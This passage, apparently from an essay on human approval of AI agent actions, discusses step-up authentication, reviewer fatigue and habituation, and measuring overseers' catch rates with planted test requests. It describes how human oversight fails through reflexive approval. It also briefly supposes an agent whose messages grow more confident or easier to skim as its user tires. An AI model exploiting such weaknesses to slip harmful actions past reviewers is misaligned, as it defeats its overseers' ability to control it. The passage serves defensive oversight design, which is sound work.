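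Counting every harmful action equally also understates the case for a short list, because deleting a customer database may do as much damage as a thousand badly worded emails. If *s* is the share of expected loss instead of the share of harmful actions, it could easily exceed 47% for a list of deletions, large payments and software releases, even if most small mistakes involve other actions.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires. In its simulations, the safest policy does not send every action to the reviewer. Because the reviewer's fatigue is built into the model, the result shows that sending fewer actions can be safer, but an employer can't use it to decide how many to send.

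A good ranking of risk also weakens the case for asking a person at all. If the organisation blocked the ten riskiest actions, it would stop all the harm among them, whereas the overseer would stop 17% of it. But if only one of the ten is harmful, blocking them all also stops nine legitimate actions. Step-up makes most sense when the organisation needs the legitimate actions to go through, or when only the overseer knows whether the agent was meant to take an action.

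### Whether a touch makes people pause

The estimate also assumes that people respond to a step-up request as they would to a request for a click. Their catch rate could be well above 17% if proving their identity makes them read more carefully. If they come to authenticate out of habit, the organisation gains proof of who was present but no extra scrutiny.

A step-up request may make people pause partly because it requires a touch, so someone clicking through a series of permission prompts can't get past it with the same movement. This fits what practitioners told Salerno and colleagues about looking harder at unusual requests, and the finding that habituation spreads less to a warning that needs a different response.

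A signature may also give the overseer more reason to check. By Herley's reasoning, people skip a check when somebody else would bear the loss. A click could have come from an agent or a colleague using the account, but a signature from a personal key removes most of the doubt about who approved an action. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the overseer expects a traceable mistake to cause them trouble at work equivalent to losing $500. A check that always reveals the harm is then worth 50 cents to them, more than the 11 cents that ten seconds of their time costs. This works only if the employer traces mistakes and the overseer knows it.

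A touch, however, is very easy to learn, and many people already make the same gesture to unlock a laptop. The best evidence that such gestures become automatic is the code-comparison experiment, in which participants approved about half of the false requests even while proving their identity.

Interrupting overseers to authenticate may even make their decisions worse. An overseer who has to find a security key may return with a less clear idea of the task, like the NIST employee who had to fetch a token. A more elaborate gesture, such as number matching, doesn't necessarily help, because it can draw attention away from the action being approved.

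The evidence that a touch becomes a reflex is stronger, because it includes people who were authenticating, while the evidence that it makes people pause comes mainly from research on warnings and from practitioners' reports about themselves. But participants in the code-comparison experiment logged in 24 times in one session, to an account with nothing in it. Their situation was very different from that of an engineer who needs a key twice a month to delete live data. A touch may well make people pause while it is rare and become a reflex once it is common. In that case, an organisation should worry more about how often it asks people to authenticate than about which gesture it requires.

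### Setting the limit locally

The right limit depends heavily on the overseers, the agent and the work, so an organisation has to find its own by measurement. It should begin with a short list of actions that could cause serious harm, and Kaul's examples are a reasonable start. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, and this distinction can also help shorten the list. If the organisation can restore a file from a backup in a minute, it can let the agent edit the file without step-up and correct any mistake afterwards.

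The organisation then plants test requests among the real ones. Each should look like something the agent might ask, but describe an action that an attentive overseer would refuse, such as sending the customer list to an unknown address. Approving a test request must have no effect, and the system should reveal the test immediately afterwards. Overseers can know in advance that tests occur, because they should refuse a harmful request whether it is planted or real.

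A small team can get useful results in a month. Five overseers who each receive one planted request a day will give 100 answers in 20 working days. If they refuse 60 of the requests, the true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. Comparing different times of day takes more data. With 50 planted requests early in the day and 50 late, a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60% would be barely distinguishable from chance variation. Answers from the same person also tend to be alike, which makes the results even less certain.

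A computer should place each planted request at a random point in the day. Otherwise, later ones may go mainly to people who approve quickly and so get through more requests, which is one possible explanation for the decline among Anthropic's testers. The organisation also needs to separate the effect of earlier requests from the effect of the hour, since an overseer may be careless at five o'clock whether they have handled three requests or 30. It can do this by sending more requests on some days than on others and comparing catch rates at the same hour. It should also compare weeks, because attention can decline from one week to the next, as it did among the students in the app-store experiment.

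Planting false requests to test overseers can change the behaviour being measured. If an overseer gets ten real step-up requests a day, adding one planted request makes 9% of the total false, which is probably far more than the agent would produce by itself. If people catch a larger share of false requests when there are more of them, the tests will raise the catch rate, but the improvement may not last if testing stops. The organisation should also record how many harmless requests people refuse, so that it can tell closer attention from a habit of refusing.

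The organisation can use these figures to work out when to ask less often. The share of expected loss that step-up prevents is the share that the guarded actions cover multiplied by the catch rate. If ten requests a day cover 70% of the expected loss and overseers catch 60% of the planted requests, step-up prevents about 42% of the loss (0.70 × 0.60). Expanding the list to 20 requests would cover 85%, but it would prevent more loss only if the catch rate stayed above 49% (0.42 / 0.85). If the catch rate fell to 45%, step-up would prevent only 38% of the loss, and the organisation should return to ten requests.

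The organisation should set this threshold before it tries the longer list, because it will be tempted to explain away a poor result afterwards. It shouldn't act on one month's figures if they are close to the threshold. If the measured rate from 100 planted requests is 45%, the true rate could easily be 50%.

Measuring the catch rate at each position in the day can show when changing overseers would work better than shortening the list. Suppose overseers catch 60% of planted requests among the first ten of the day and 30% among the next ten, for an average of 45%. If a second overseer took over after the tenth request and began at 60%, the two together could answer all 20 and prevent about 51% of the loss. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating people between tasks to prevent fatigue. It also recommends that nobody who benefits from an agent's work should approve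 it, which would matter for an engineer trying to finish a release before a deadline.

If people miss most planted requests even at the start of the day, asking less often is unlikely to help much. The prompt may not make clear that an action is harmful, or they may not know enough to judge it. In that case the organisation needs clearer prompts, training or a more qualified overseer. It could also delay the action to give someone time to cancel it.

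Organisations can use records they already keep to decide where to test next, but these records can't replace planted requests. Approval rates are ambiguous, and response times can mislead too. Yu and colleagues found that programmers took longer to respond to agents' proposals as they gained experience, and suggest that the proposals were waiting longer in a queue while the programmers spent less time reviewing them. An organisation should therefore measure response time from when the overseer opens a request, not from when the agent sends it.

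The same study found that the programmers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. An overseer who shows this pattern is worth testing earlier, though a better agent could also produce it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also suggests checking whether an agent's messages become more confident or easier to skim as its user tires, since that change could itself lower the catch rate.

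The organisation should measure the catch rate again whenever it updates the agent, redesigns the prompt or changes the list of guarded actions. Even an improvement to the agent can lower the catch rate by making harmful requests rarer.
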